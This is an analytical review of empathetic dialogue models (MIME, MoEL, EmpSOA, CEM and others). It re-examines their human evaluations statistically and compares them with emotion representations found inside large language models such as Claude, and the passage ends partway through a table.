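Majumder and colleagues evaluated MIME's replies in 128 test conversations, four for each of the 32 emotion labels. Three annotators rated every reply from 1 to 5 for empathy (how much emotional understanding it shows), relevance (how closely it keeps to the topic) and fluency (how clear the language is). They did not rate whether a reply would help the user or suit the user's situation. MIME's reply to the user who envied a surgeon's salary, "i would be so jealous!", could score well on all three scales.

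The annotators compared MIME with MoEL and with a plain multitask Transformer, the kind of single-decoder model that MoEL was designed to improve on. Majumder and colleagues also report ratings for two ablations of MIME, which are versions with part of the model removed to measure what that part contributed.

| Model | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask Transformer | 3.67 | 3.47 | 4.30 |
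| MoEL | 3.71 | 3.32 | 4.31 |
| MIME | 3.87 | 3.60 | 4.28 |
| MIME with grouping but no mimicry | 3.67 | 3.63 | 4.09 |
| MIME with neither | 3.14 | 3.58 | 4.23 |

MIME's empathy score is 0.16 higher than MoEL's and 0.20 higher than the multitask Transformer's. A lead of 0.16 is equivalent to one extra point in about every sixth rating. Each score is the average of 384 ratings, but Majumder and colleagues don't report how widely the ratings varied or how well the annotators agreed. Suppose the ratings had a standard deviation of 1. If all 384 were independent, the standard error of the difference between two models would be √(2/384), or about 0.07, and the lead over MoEL would be 2.2 standard errors. If the three annotators always gave a reply the same score, there would be only 128 independent ratings per model, the standard error would be about 0.125, and the lead would be 1.3 standard errors,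 which chance could easily produce. Real annotators fall somewhere in between. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.27 for ratings of MoEL's replies, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

MIME's advantage over MoEL is mostly in replies to happy users. For positive emotions, MIME scored 4.00 for empathy and MoEL 3.73; for negative emotions, they scored 3.80 and 3.76. One of MoEL's figures must be wrong, because its overall average of 3.71 is lower than both of these scores. But whichever figure is corrected to fit the other two, MIME leads by at least 0.27 for positive emotions and at most 0.10 for negative ones. This is a little surprising, since Majumder and colleagues designed the mixture of matching and comforting emotion mainly for unhappy users. MIME's lead over the multitask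 Transformer is more even, at 0.23 for positive emotions and 0.19 for negative ones.

### Side-by-side comparisons

In a separate A/B test, three annotators compared two replies to the same conversation and chose the better one or declared a tie. The majority choice stood, and a fourth annotator settled three-way splits. MIME won 38.82% of its comparisons with MoEL and lost 28.32%.

On 128 conversations, that is about 50 wins, 36 losses and 42 ties. A sign test leaves out the ties and asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 50 to 36. In 86 tosses the expected number of heads is 43, with a standard deviation of √86/2, or 4.64. With the usual correction for whole numbers, the result lies

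(50 − 43 − 0.5) / 4.64 = 1.40

standard deviations from the mean. A fair coin lands at least that far out, in one direction or the other, about 16% of the time (p ≈ 0.16). So the test does not separate MIME's lead over MoEL from chance. A split of 53 to 33 would have passed the conventional threshold of 0.05.

This doesn't show that the two models are equally good. Even if annotators truly preferred MIME in 58% of the cases they could decide, the observed share, a test of this size would reach the threshold only about 30% of the time.

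The other two comparisons favour MIME more clearly. It beat the multitask Transformer by about 54 to 31 (p ≈ 0.02) and a version of itself without the random draws by 51 to 30 (p ≈ 0.03). A standard correction for three comparisons lowers the significance threshold to about 0.017, and neither result is clearly below it.

These counts are partly reconstructed from percentages. The percentages for the version without random draws match 51, 30 and 47 conversations out of 128, but some of the others don't match whole numbers. For instance, MIME lost to the multitask Transformer 24.60% of the time, which would be about 31.5 conversations. Counting all 384 individual votes doesn't produce a whole number either. Majumder and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but it is too small to change the conclusions.

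### What grouping and mimicry each add

The ablation gives the most direct evidence about MIME's two main ideas, polarity grouping and mimicry. Without either, the model blends all 32 emotions in a single distribution and scores 3.14 for empathy. Grouping the emotions by polarity raises the score by 0.53 to 3.67, and adding the mimicry rule raises it by another 0.20 to 3.87. Majumder and colleagues attribute a drop of 0.73 to the absence of grouping, but the version they cite also lacks mimicry, so 0.73 is the combined effect of both.

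Grouping appears to help MIME more than mimicry does, but it only raises MIME's score to 3.67, the same as that of the multitask Transformer, a simpler model with no emotion groups. Without grouping, MIME scores much lower than the simpler model, so some other part of MIME apparently lowers the score and grouping makes up for the loss. BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a reply shares with the human listener's, follows the same pattern as the human ratings. It is 2.45 for MIME with neither idea, 2.96 with grouping and 2.92 for the multitask Transformer. BLEU is a poor guide to quality, however, because many good replies share few words with the listener's.

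On these numbers, MIME's whole lead over the multitask Transformer comes from the last step, the mimicry rule. Majumder and colleagues switched the rule off by passing the two blends on directly, without swapping them according to the user's polarity. The network could still put negative emotion into a reply to a sad user, so the 0.20 is the effect of the swap alone. A model can benefit from the swap without imitating the user, because the later layers can infer from the order of the blends whether the classifier judged the user's emotion to be positive or negative, and that information may be useful in itself. Giving the decoder the same information as a separate input would help to show whether the gain comes from mimicry or from the polarity information.

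Majumder and colleagues did not test mimicry without grouping, and their rule could not run without two groups to swap. They also did not test groups that ignore polarity, such as 13 labels drawn at random and the remaining 19. If those groups had also raised empathy to 3.67, the benefit would come from having two blends rather than from separating positive and negative emotions.

The ablation also undermines the abstract's claim that grouping and mimicry make replies more relevant, not only more empathetic. MIME scores 3.58 for relevance without either idea and 3.60 with both, and the two older models score lower than both versions. Elsewhere in the paper, Majumder and colleagues suggest that MIME's replies are more relevant because the shared emotion embeddings carry more of the context into the reply. This explanation fits the ablation better.

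The MIME paper also plots the emotion embeddings, reducing each from 300 numbers to two by keeping only the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The positive and negative labels form more clearly separate clusters in the model with mimicry, which the paper interprets as better understanding of emotion. It does not measure the separation numerically. The clusters are also weak evidence of understanding, because the network was given the lists of positive and negative emotions and trained with a rule that depends on them.

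### Later comparisons of MIME and MoEL

Researchers who propose a new model usually retrain older ones for comparison. They have a reason to make their own model look good but little reason to favour either MIME or MoEL, so their results are a useful check on how those two compare.

Three groups had people rate MIME and MoEL on 100 conversations. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing Emotion Consensus and Utilizing Unpaired Data for Empathetic Dialogue Generation*, used three professional annotators. Chen, Li and Yang (2022), in *EmpHi*, used five volunteers with master's degrees and ran the original code for both models with its default settings. *Emp-RFT* used three workers. The table lists their scores with those of Majumder and colleagues and those that Lin and colleagues published for MoEL. Some panels rate more generously than others, so only scores in the same row are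 comparable.

| Source of ratings | Empathy: multitask | Empathy: MoEL | Empathy: MIME | Relevance: multitask | Relevance: MoEL | Relevance: MIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 3.36 | 3.44 | – | 3.57 | 3.70 | – |
| Majumder and colleagues, 2020 | 3.67 | 3.71 | 3.87 | 3.47 | 3.32 | 3.60 |
| Shen and colleagues | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.40 | 3.21 | 3.65 | 3.79 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2.68 | 3.18 | 2.89 | 2.58 | 3.18 | 2.90 |
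| *Emp-RFT* | – | 3.25 | 3.23 | – | 3.73 | 3.78 |

MIME scores higher than the multitask Transformer for empathy in every study that rated both, by 0.20 to 0.32, so that result seems fairly solid. Its lead over MoEL is less consistent. It shrinks to 0.05 in Shen and colleagues' ratings, disappears in *Emp-RFT* and becomes a deficit of 0.29 in Chen and colleagues'. Together with the sign test, these ratings give little reason to believe that people find two polarity blends more empathetic than MoEL's 32 separate decoders.

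In the MIME paper, Majumder and colleagues found MoEL less relevant than the multitask Transformer, whereas Lin and colleagues had found it more relevant, by 3.70 to 3.57. Lin and colleagues asked whether replies seemed appropriate to the conversation as well as on-topic, while Majumder and colleagues asked only about the topic. A stock condolence can be appropriate without mentioning anything the user said, so the narrower question might have lowered MoEL's score. But Shen and colleagues also asked about the topic, and MoEL still led by 0.44. Chance, or a poorly trained copy of one of the models, may be a better explanation.

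### Varied words and varied emotions

Majumder and colleagues say that MIME's random draws make its replies more emotionally varied than those of earlier models, but they don't measure variety. Their evidence is an A/B test and three printed pairs of replies, both comparing MIME with a version that has no random draws. Annotators in the test chose the better reply, not the more varied one. In two of the printed pairs, the emotion hardly changes. For example, MIME told a parent whose son had graduated "congrats! that is a great accomplishment!" with the random draws and "that is great! how old is he?" without them.

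Later researchers measured Distinct-1, the number of different words in a model's replies as a percentage of all the words it generated. They include the three groups above, as well as Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) in *Don't Lose Yourself! Empathetic Response Generation via Explicit Self-Other Awareness* and Qian, Zhang and Liu (2023) in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation*.

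| Distinct-1 (%) | Multitask | MoEL | MIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| *Emp-RFT* | – | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Qian and colleagues | – | 0.47 | 0.45 |

A score of 0.40 means four different words for every thousand generated. Human listeners' replies scored about 7 in Chen and colleagues' comparison. MIME scores below MoEL in four of the five studies, and below the multitask Transformer in all three that included it. MIME also scores below MoEL in all five on Distinct-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words. The printed replies are repetitive too. Chen and colleagues' copy of MIME answered "I am sorry to hear that. I hope you get it!" to a user who owned a gun and wanted to be able to protect a son. Shen and colleagues' copy gave the same two sentences, after an "Oh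 no!", to someone who had been skydiving.

However, a model could have a wide emotional range and still get a low Distinct-1, because varied emotion doesn't require varied wording. The replies "that is great", "that is awful" and "that is scary" express three emotions, but only five of their nine words are different, which gives a Distinct-1 of 56%. "I'm sorry to hear that", "my condolences" and "what terrible news" express much the same emotion and score 100% because they repeat no words.

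Distinct-1 also measures variety across replies to different conversations, while MIME's random draws are meant to vary the replies to the same one. A direct test would generate many replies to each message and have people label the emotion in each. Without such a test, the low scores don't refute Majumder and colleagues' claim, but they do indicate that MIME didn't solve the problem of generic replies. Workers in *Emp-RFT* rated how well replies avoided being generic, giving MIME 2.83 out of 5 and MoEL 2.85.

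Chen and colleagues measured another kind of variety, the range of intents in replies, such as questioning, agreeing and sympathising. They trained a classifier to recognise these intents, and it was right 88% of the time. Human listeners used a range of intents with sad speakers, whereas MIME mostly sympathised, and Chen and colleagues call its empathy monotonous. MIME's mix of intents had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.95 from the human mix, where zero means identical distributions. MoEL's was closer at 1.55, and the multitask Transformer's was much further away at 4.57.

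### Errors of polarity

Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that "surprised" doesn't always belong in the positive group. One test user was surprised to learn that someone they admired didn't feel the same way about them, and MIME tends to respond cheerfully to unpleasant surprises like this. The researchers propose a new label, "shocked", for these cases, which would require relabelling part of the dataset.

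The negative group has similar problems. It includes "anticipating", "nostalgic" and "sentimental", but the listeners in EmpatheticDialogues often treated the first two as pleasant. Rashkin and colleagues list "sounds", "good" and "hope" as the listeners' most-used words for anticipating speakers, and "good", "like" and "time" for nostalgic ones. For sentimental speakers the words are "that's", "oh" and "like", which suggest neither polarity. These three labels and "surprised" together cover 14% of the training conversations and 16 of the 128 that the annotators rated.

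MIME can reply suitably even when the emotion label is doubtful. One user with the label "anticipating" was looking forward to a beach holiday, and MIME answered, "that is awesome! i have been there. i hope you have a great time!" Either the classifier chose a positive label such as "excited", or the later layers had learned to produce cheerful replies even with the negative blend in the mimicking slot. The tone suits the user, but the claim to have been there is false.

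Misclassification adds to these errors. MIME's original classifier was right 34% of the time, and later copies were about as weak, at 35% (Shen and colleagues), 31% (Qian and colleagues) and 30% (Zhao and colleagues). MoEL was about as inaccurate, scoring within 1.5 percentage points of MIME in each of these later studies, but misclassification matters more in MIME because a wrong label can swap the two blends. This may have happened with the reply "that must have been so embarrassing".

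Even a correct emotion label can become outdated during a conversation. In an example from *Emp-RFT*, a user is angry with a roommate who steals food. The listener suggests a small fridge with a lock, and the user likes the idea and knows where to buy one cheaply. The user has cheered up by then, but the dataset labels the whole conversation "furious". MIME replies, "I am sorry to hear that", and says it hopes the user won't face the problem. MoEL makes the same mistake. In conversations with more than one turn, MIME's empathy rating fell from 3.23 to 2.94 and MoEL's from 3.25 to 2.97.

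### Replies with the right polarity that still don't suit

Other failures have little to do with polarity. A user whose friends all live abroad wrote of feeling lonely, and the copy of MIME trained by Zhao and colleagues replied, "I am sorry to hear that. Do you have any friends?" The condolence matches the user's emotion, but the question is hurtful and the user had already answered it. The woman whose husband had lost his job hoped he would soon find work, and Shen and colleagues' copy replied, "That is a good thing to do. I hope you have a good job!" Her label is "hopeful", so the mimicry rule would favour a positive reply, but this one ignores the job loss and wishes her a good job instead of her husband. The jealous reply about the surgeon's salary matches the user's exact emotion but encourages the envy.

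Several of MIME's designers reached a similar view within a year. In *Exemplars-guided Empathetic Response Generation Controlled by the Elements of Human Communication*, Majumder, Gelbukh and colleagues (2021) wrote that the emotion of a reply is "far from the complete picture" of empathy. For their study, three annotators rated 100 of MIME's replies and gave them an average empathy score of 3.00, compared with 4.48 for the human listeners' replies. MIME's original evaluation included no human replies, so readers could not tell how far its empathy score of 3.87 was from a human score.

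The annotators also rated three components of empathy, each from 1 to 3. "Emotional presence" is whether the reply expresses a feeling that fits the user's. "Interpretation" is whether it shows a correct understanding of the situation, with the top score for replies that also mention a similar experience. "Exploration" is whether it asks about the situation, with the top score for a specific question.

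| Component | MIME | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional presence | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| Interpretation | 1.40 | 1.92 |
| Exploration | 1.22 | 2.34 |

MIME comes close to the human listeners in expressing emotion, which grouping and mimicry were designed to improve. It is much further behind them in understanding the user's situation and asking about it. For example, one user was terrified because their father had phoned, crying out for help, and they had to drive to his house. MIME replied, "That is good to hear. How did he die?"

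## EmpSOA and the objection that sharing a feeling is not empathy

Zhao and colleagues think models like MIME have the wrong aim. They argue that sharing a feeling is only the first stage of empathy, and they built EmpSOA ("SOA" stands for self-other awareness) to go beyond that stage.

### The objection

Zhao and colleagues start from the claim that people must keep their own view distinct from the other person's to empathise. They take this from the psychologist Carl Rogers, who described empathy as sensing another's private world as if it were your own, without losing the "as if". They claim that earlier models, including MoEL and MIME, detect the user's emotion and converge on it, and so stop at emotional contagion. In their example, a model that only shares a user's sadness replies "so sorry to hear that", which they think reinforces the sadness. In their view, a self-aware model would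 treat the sadness as the user's and try to cheer them up.

The claim about people has support in psychology. Anuradha Welivita and Pearl Pu, in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, cite neuroscience research on people who lose track of whose emotion they are feeling and can become distressed themselves. The researchers recommend compassion instead, which is concern together with a wish to help. But knowing that a feeling is someone else's doesn't tell you what to do about it. Ruth can know that the break-up isn't hers and still think that her friend needs company more than cheering up. Zhao and colleagues also assume a duty to cheer people up, but they don't argue for it.

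"Contagion" is also an odd word for what these programs do, since it means coming to feel another person's emotion. "Mimicry" would be fairer. Even then, "so sorry to hear that" is a poor example, because it expresses sympathy, as Tom's reply did. Someone who says it is already treating the trouble as the other person's.

### Whether MIME only matches the user's emotion

The claim about earlier models does not hold for MIME, which Majumder and colleagues designed to mix some comforting positive emotion into its replies to unhappy users. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe MIME, in their list of baselines, as mimicking the user's emotion "to a varying degree".

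A weaker version of the objection still holds. MIME derives its positive and negative blends from the same summary of the conversation, and no part of the network represents what the listener thinks, knows or wants. The network distinguishes the two people only through an embedding that marks who wrote each word. Adding hope to sadness changes the mood of a reply but doesn't add a second point of view. With the user who envied a surgeon's salary, for instance, MIME's reply only echoed the jealousy, whereas the human listener's remark about stress required a view of the situation that the user didn't already have.

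A model trained to imitate the listeners in EmpatheticDialogues would also learn to mirror the speaker's emotion to some extent, even without a mimicry rule. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation*, ran an emotion classifier over the dataset's messages and found that listeners tend to do this, though other patterns occur too.

### Two graphs and a gate

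EmpSOA keeps separate records of the user (the "other") and the listener (the "self"). Both records draw on COMET, a language model trained to make commonsense inferences about everyday events. Given a message, COMET predicts how the person in it feels, what they intended, what they needed beforehand, what they will want next and how the event affects them. Zhao and colleagues treat the first prediction as emotional knowledge and the other four as cognitive.

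Each record is a graph, which is a set of linked items. The user's graph contains the user's messages, COMET's emotional and cognitive inferences about each message, and two items that summarize the user's emotional and cognitive states separately. The listener's graph has the same structure. EmpSOA repeatedly updates every item with a weighted mix of the items linked to it, so that the summaries gather information from the messages and inferences.

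A gate then merges each person's two summaries into one list of numbers, S for the self and O for the other. EmpSOA attaches S to the listener's words and O to the user's words, and from these it computes two versions of the context, C_S and C_O. Another gate combines them:

g = sigmoid(W [C_S, C_O] + b)

C = g × C_S + (1 − g) × C_O

The model learns W and b, and the multiplication is element by element. The weights on the self and other versions add up to one, which MIME's gate does not require of the weights for its two passes. Where g is 0.3, the self version has a weight of 30% and the other version has a weight of 70%. The decoder also receives a gated mix of S and O each time it chooses a word.

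EmpSOA builds the listener's graph from what the listener has already written, so before the first reply the graph contains only the two summary items. These start as random numbers, and there are no listener messages to update them. Welivita and Pu count 51,263 listener messages in 24,856 conversations, so this problem affects nearly half of all listener messages. For these first replies, EmpSOA's representation of the listener reflects only general patterns learned in training. In later turns, its "self" consists of inferences about the person who wrote the listener's earlier messages.

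### How much the separation contributes

Five professional annotators compared EmpSOA's replies with those of three other models, using 100 pairs of replies. Asked which reply was more empathetic, they preferred EmpSOA to CEM, a model described below, by 47.0% to 37.4%. They also preferred it to Li and colleagues' model, KEMP, by 45.8% to 33.8%, and to EmpDG, which tracks emotion in single words as well as whole conversations, by 49.8% to 35.6%. The annotators did not compare EmpSOA with MIME.

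Zhao and colleagues report all three results as significant at the 0.05 level. The percentages fit a total of 500 votes, which makes the result against CEM 235 to 187. A sign test would give p ≈ 0.02 if the votes were independent. But the annotators agreed moderately well (a kappa between 0.41 and 0.6), so the five votes on each pair are not independent. If the correlation between them is about 0.5, p rises to between 0.15 and 0.2. The evidence for the lead over EmpDG is stronger, and its p-value would stay near 0.05 under the same assumption.

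EmpSOA identified the user's emotion in 48.32% of test cases, compared with 37.34% for CEM and about 30% for MIME. Zhao and colleagues trained several variants to find out where such gains came from. The table includes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the human listener's words, so lower is better.

| Version of EmpSOA | Emotion accuracy (%) | Distinct-2 (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
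| Full model | 48.32 | 3.96 | 35.02 |
| Self and other merged in one graph | 47.44 | 3.34 | 35.88 |
| Only the other's representation used | 47.10 | 3.18 | 35.78 |
| Only the self's representation used | 35.07 | 2.03 | 38.44 |
| No graphs or later self-other steps | 34.71 | 2.19 | 37.18 |

The full model is 13.61 percentage points more accurate at recognising emotion than the version without graphs, and the merged version achieves 12.73 of those points. Separating self from other therefore adds only 0.88 points, or about 6% of the gain. Most of the gain must come from what the full and merged versions share, such as COMET's inferences. The separation accounts for more of the improvement in Distinct-2 (35%) and perplexity (40%), so it may help more with wording than with recognising emotion.

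The version that uses only the self does about as badly as the one with no graphs. Zhao and colleagues compare this version to a selfish person who neglects other people's feelings. A simpler explanation is that the user's emotion is in the user's messages.

The merged version may understate the value of distinguishing the two people. Zhao and colleagues describe merging the graphs but don't mention removing the encoder's markers for who wrote each message, so this version could probably still distinguish them. They also didn't ask people to rate the variants. The figures measure emotion labels, varied wording and word prediction rather than empathy, which is what the objection is about.

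### Inferring causes and needs

EmpSOA took its use of COMET from CEM, which addresses a different weakness in MIME. *CEM* (Sabour, Zheng and Huang, 2021) argued that a listener needs cognitive as well as affective empathy, and that knowing the user's emotion isn't enough to understand their situation. CEM applies COMET to the user's latest message, attaches the inferences to every word of the conversation and weights the results with a gate borrowed from MIME. COMET's training data also covers the person's character, but Sabour and colleagues left this out because it would involve judging the user.

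In one of their examples, a user had decided "I was ready for a puppy" and told people so. MIME replied, "That is so sweet! I bet you are so proud!" COMET inferred that the user wanted a dog and a companion, and CEM replied, "That is great! Did you get a good dog?" CEM's question is about the right subject but assumes that the user has already found a dog.

Three crowd workers compared CEM and MIME on 100 pairs of replies, judging CEM more empathetic in 50.3% of votes and MIME in 41.6%. Sabour and colleagues report the difference as significant at the 0.05 level with a sign test. However, the percentages correspond to about 151 votes against 125, and a two-sided sign test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.13, even if the votes are independent.

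CEM's replies are also more varied than MIME's, with a Distinct-2 of 2.99% against 1.90%. Much of this difference comes from an extra training penalty that discourages common words, without which CEM scored 1.96%. EmpSOA uses the same penalty and MIME doesn't, so self-awareness alone doesn't explain EmpSOA's more varied wording.

COMET's inferences can also describe the wrong person. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qi, 2026) shows its output for a user who complains that friends never pay and always leave the user with the bill. The inferred intentions include "to avoid paying bills", and the inferred feelings include "happy" and "satisfied". These fit the friends much better than the user. EmpSOA relies on the same version of COMET, so its graph of the user's point of view could contain inferences that fit someone else.

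Later models combine emotion and inferred knowledge more elaborately. *CASE* (2022) is designed to match each inference to a suitable emotion, such as "to try harder" with "hopeful". Qi lists models with emotion accuracies of up to 55.92%, but the most accurate ones, like Qi's own, also take as input the speaker's written description of the situation, which the human listeners never saw. Qi's model raised accuracy from CEM's 39.11% to 46.09%. A language model judge found no significant gain in empathy, but human raters in a small study favoured the new model.

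Other ratings suggest that these additions make a modest difference. Three graduate students rated replies for *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* and gave average empathy scores of 2.11 to MoEL, 2.22 to CEM and 2.27 to CASE. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, now an old model, scored 4.19. ChatGPT's wording was also much more varied. In *Is ChatGPT Equipped with Emotional Dialogue Capabilities?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured a Distinct-2 of 23.23% for ChatGPT and 3.87% for EmpSOA.

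### What human listeners do

Welivita and Pu approached the problem from the other end, by examining what people do when they reply. They took 20 conversations from EmpatheticDialogues for each of eight emotions, and an expert labelled every sentence the listeners wrote with its intent. The 521 sentences fell into 15 categories, including these:

| Intent | Share of listeners' sentences (%) |
|---|---|
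| Questioning | 24.38 |
| Acknowledging | 22.46 |
| Agreeing | 9.60 |
| Consoling | 7.87 |
| Encouraging | 5.37 |
| Sympathising | 5.37 |
| Suggesting | 4.03 |
| Relating to own experience | 3.84 |
| Advising | 2.69 |

Questioning and acknowledging make up almost half the sentences. Neither requires the listener to match the speaker's emotion or offer the opposite one. Welivita and Pu suggest that questions show interest and keep the listener from jumping to conclusions, and that acknowledgement lets speakers know they are entitled to their feelings. Polarity still matters in this scheme, because "I hope they find a vaccine soon" counts as encouraging after good news and consoling after bad news.

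The sample is small, and one person's judgement determined the labels. Sabour and colleagues report that more than half of the replies in the training set contain "sorry to hear", which is hard to reconcile with a 5% share for sympathising, even allowing for replies with several sentences. Welivita and Pu also trained a classifier to label the whole dataset and found intents in similar proportions, but the classifier was only 66% accurate.

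*ReflectDiffu* (Yuan, Di and colleagues, 2024) combines these intents with MIME's split of emotion into positive and negative representations. After splitting the emotion, the model chooses an intent from a short list for the user's emotion. The list for lonely users contains consoling, encouraging and "neutral", while suggesting appears only for angry and disappointed users. These lists are weak evidence about what lonely people need, because none of them includes questioning, the most common intent in Welivita and Pu's count.

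### Advice for a lonely user

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the benefit of self-awareness with the lonely user whose friends all live abroad. The replies from MIME, EmpDG, KEMP and CEM all express sympathy, and MIME's also includes the unfortunate question about whether the user has any friends. EmpSOA's reply expresses sympathy too, but adds a suggestion that the user find someone to talk to in the city and "meet some new people".

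Zhao and colleagues credit the advice to self-awareness. But this is a first reply, so the listener's graph contains no messages or inferences. The advice more likely comes from patterns in the training data, where the human listener in this conversation made a similar suggestion. The example also can't show that earlier models failed to distinguish self from other, because EmpSOA's reply opens with the same apology as theirs.

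EmpSOA's advice addresses the cause of the loneliness and gives the user more to answer than a bare "I'm sorry", which could follow almost any bad news. Its reply is probably the most useful of the five models' replies.

Saying this so early is still risky. The user didn't ask for advice, has probably thought of meeting people already, and may miss these particular friends. Suggesting and advising together make up less than 7% of the sentences in Welivita and Pu's sample, and they found that suggestions become more common towards the end of a conversation, after listeners have asked questions. Some chatbot users today complain about unrequested advice. The human listener was more tactful, first acknowledging the loneliness and then asking whether the user could join a club. Asking how long the user had lived apart from their friends might have been better still, because the answer would help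 show whether advice was welcome.

Human ratings don't settle the matter, because raters may count advice as empathy. *Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection* (2022) asked raters whether a model responds "empathetically enough or give suggestions". Its model, SEEK, beat MIME on empathy by 31.4% to 22.2%, and the remaining comparisons were ties. Zhao and colleagues asked which reply better understood the user's feelings and situation. A reply can do well on either question and still not be what the lonely user wanted.

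## Emotion representations in large language models

MoEL, MIME and EmpSOA all have parts built specifically to handle emotion. The chatbots that most people use now are large language models, which generally have no such parts. A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and its developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Researchers have nevertheless found emotion clusters inside these models that no one designed, with polarity as the main axis.

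### From emotion modules to general models

In 2023, Qian and colleagues tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on EmpatheticDialogues without training it on the dataset. They gave it a description of the task, an instruction to acknowledge the speaker's feelings and five example conversations, and asked for the listener's next message. Three annotators rated replies to 100 conversations for empathy on a scale of 1 to 5. ChatGPT averaged 4.64 and CEM, the model that infers causes and needs, averaged 3.08. When annotators compared the two directly, they found ChatGPT's reply more empathetic 89.3% of the time and CEM's 1.3%.

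Results like these removed most of the reason for building emotion modules. A module needs labelled conversations and its own training, and it covers only a fixed list of emotions, whereas anyone can instruct a general model in a few sentences. Some researchers still design emotion components, as Qi did in 2026, but they now have to justify the extra work when a general model does well without it.

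Qian and colleagues' comparison of MIME with ChatGPT doesn't show that grouping emotions by polarity is useless. They compared the two only on automatic measures, so no annotator in their study saw MIME's replies. ChatGPT also differed from MIME in size, training data and its use of human feedback, which is training that adjusts a model based on people's judgements of its replies. MIME has 17.8 million parameters, while large language models have tens or hundreds of billions. Measuring what grouping contributes would require training the same large model with and without it.

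ChatGPT's lead probably doesn't come from better recognition of the emotion label. When Qian and colleagues asked it to infer the speaker's emotion, its accuracy was 39.18%, compared with 38.92% for CASE, one of the small models. Yet annotators found ChatGPT more empathetic than CASE in 92.7% of comparisons.

In a variant of the test, ChatGPT first had to infer the user's emotion and the situation behind it, which seemed to improve its replies. Annotators found them more empathetic than its ordinary replies by 59.3% to 17.3%. One user feared that the girl he liked preferred somebody else, and planned to talk to her once she returned from abroad. CEM replied, "Well, you will be fine," and ChatGPT called his plan a good one. With the extra step, ChatGPT acknowledged that her absence made things harder and asked how he might approach the conversation. Because the step covers the situation as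 well as the emotion, the preference can't be attributed to emotion alone, but the step does have a general model do some of the work that designers had assigned to separate modules.

### How researchers found emotion vectors in Claude

The most detailed study of emotion inside a large language model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic examined its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories, spread over 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey "nervous" through details such as sweaty palms and pacing.

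The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes each word. For each emotion e they calculated

v_e = (average activation for stories about e) − (average activation across all the emotions)

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation they found in emotionally neutral dialogues. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activations. The more closely the activations at a word point in that direction, the more active the emotion is there.

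MIME's designers gave it an embedding for each emotion label, whereas Claude had no component for emotion, and the researchers used their list of 171 emotion words only to search the model after it was trained. The search could find only emotions on that list, so 171 is not a count of the emotions that Claude distinguishes.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors respond to more than emotional words. In the prompt, a user says they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol and are no longer in pain, then asks for help getting more of the drug. Only the dose varied. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, than at 1,000, especially just before the reply. The user is cheerful in both versions, so a system that matched the user's polarity would prepare a cheerful reply even to the overdose.

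### Polarity and arousal

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions in which the 171 vectors differ most. The main one accounts for 26% of the variation and runs roughly from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated for pleasantness, its correlation with those ratings was 0.81. The next direction accounts for 15% and corresponds to arousal, which is how intense or energetic an emotion is. Outrage and enthusiasm are both high in arousal, and nostalgia is low. This direction's correlation with human ratings of arousal was 0.66.

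Polarity is the main axis in other models too. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 with human ratings in two smaller models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B and found a correlation of 0.72. This version of Gemma was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, so the polarity axis doesn't depend on assistant training. Arousal was less reliable, matching human ratings only in the later part of the network and only when Hollowell used the full list of emotions.

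Hollowell used stories written by Claude, as the original study did, which could make the two studies' results look more alike than they are. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using the Reddit comments in GoEmotions. They fitted a polarity axis and an arousal axis in Llama 3.1-8B, then compared them with people's ratings of 44,728 English words. The correlation was 0.71 for polarity but only 0.23 for arousal. Single words may be a harsh test of arousal, which depends more on context.

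A model can have this structure without a sophisticated grasp of emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues expected much simpler models to show a similar structure, and Hollowell found a polarity correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's word embeddings, before the network combines any words.

Majumder and colleagues divided their emotion labels by intuition, and these studies suggest that polarity was the right axis if they could use only one. But the two main directions in Claude together account for 41% of the variation, so MIME's mimicry rule doesn't account for more than half of it.

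### Ten clusters compared with MIME's two groups

Sofroniew and colleagues also used an algorithm to group similar vectors into clusters. They tried several numbers of clusters and present the result for ten. Claude named the clusters. Of MIME's 32 labels, 22 are among the 171 words, and the table shows the cluster each one belongs to.

| Cluster in Claude | Words | Some other members | MIME's positive labels | MIME's negative labels |
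|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | happy, thrilled | joyful, excited | – |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, relaxed | content | – |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | loving, sympathetic | grateful, hopeful | sentimental |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | smug, vindictive | proud | – |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful | – | – |
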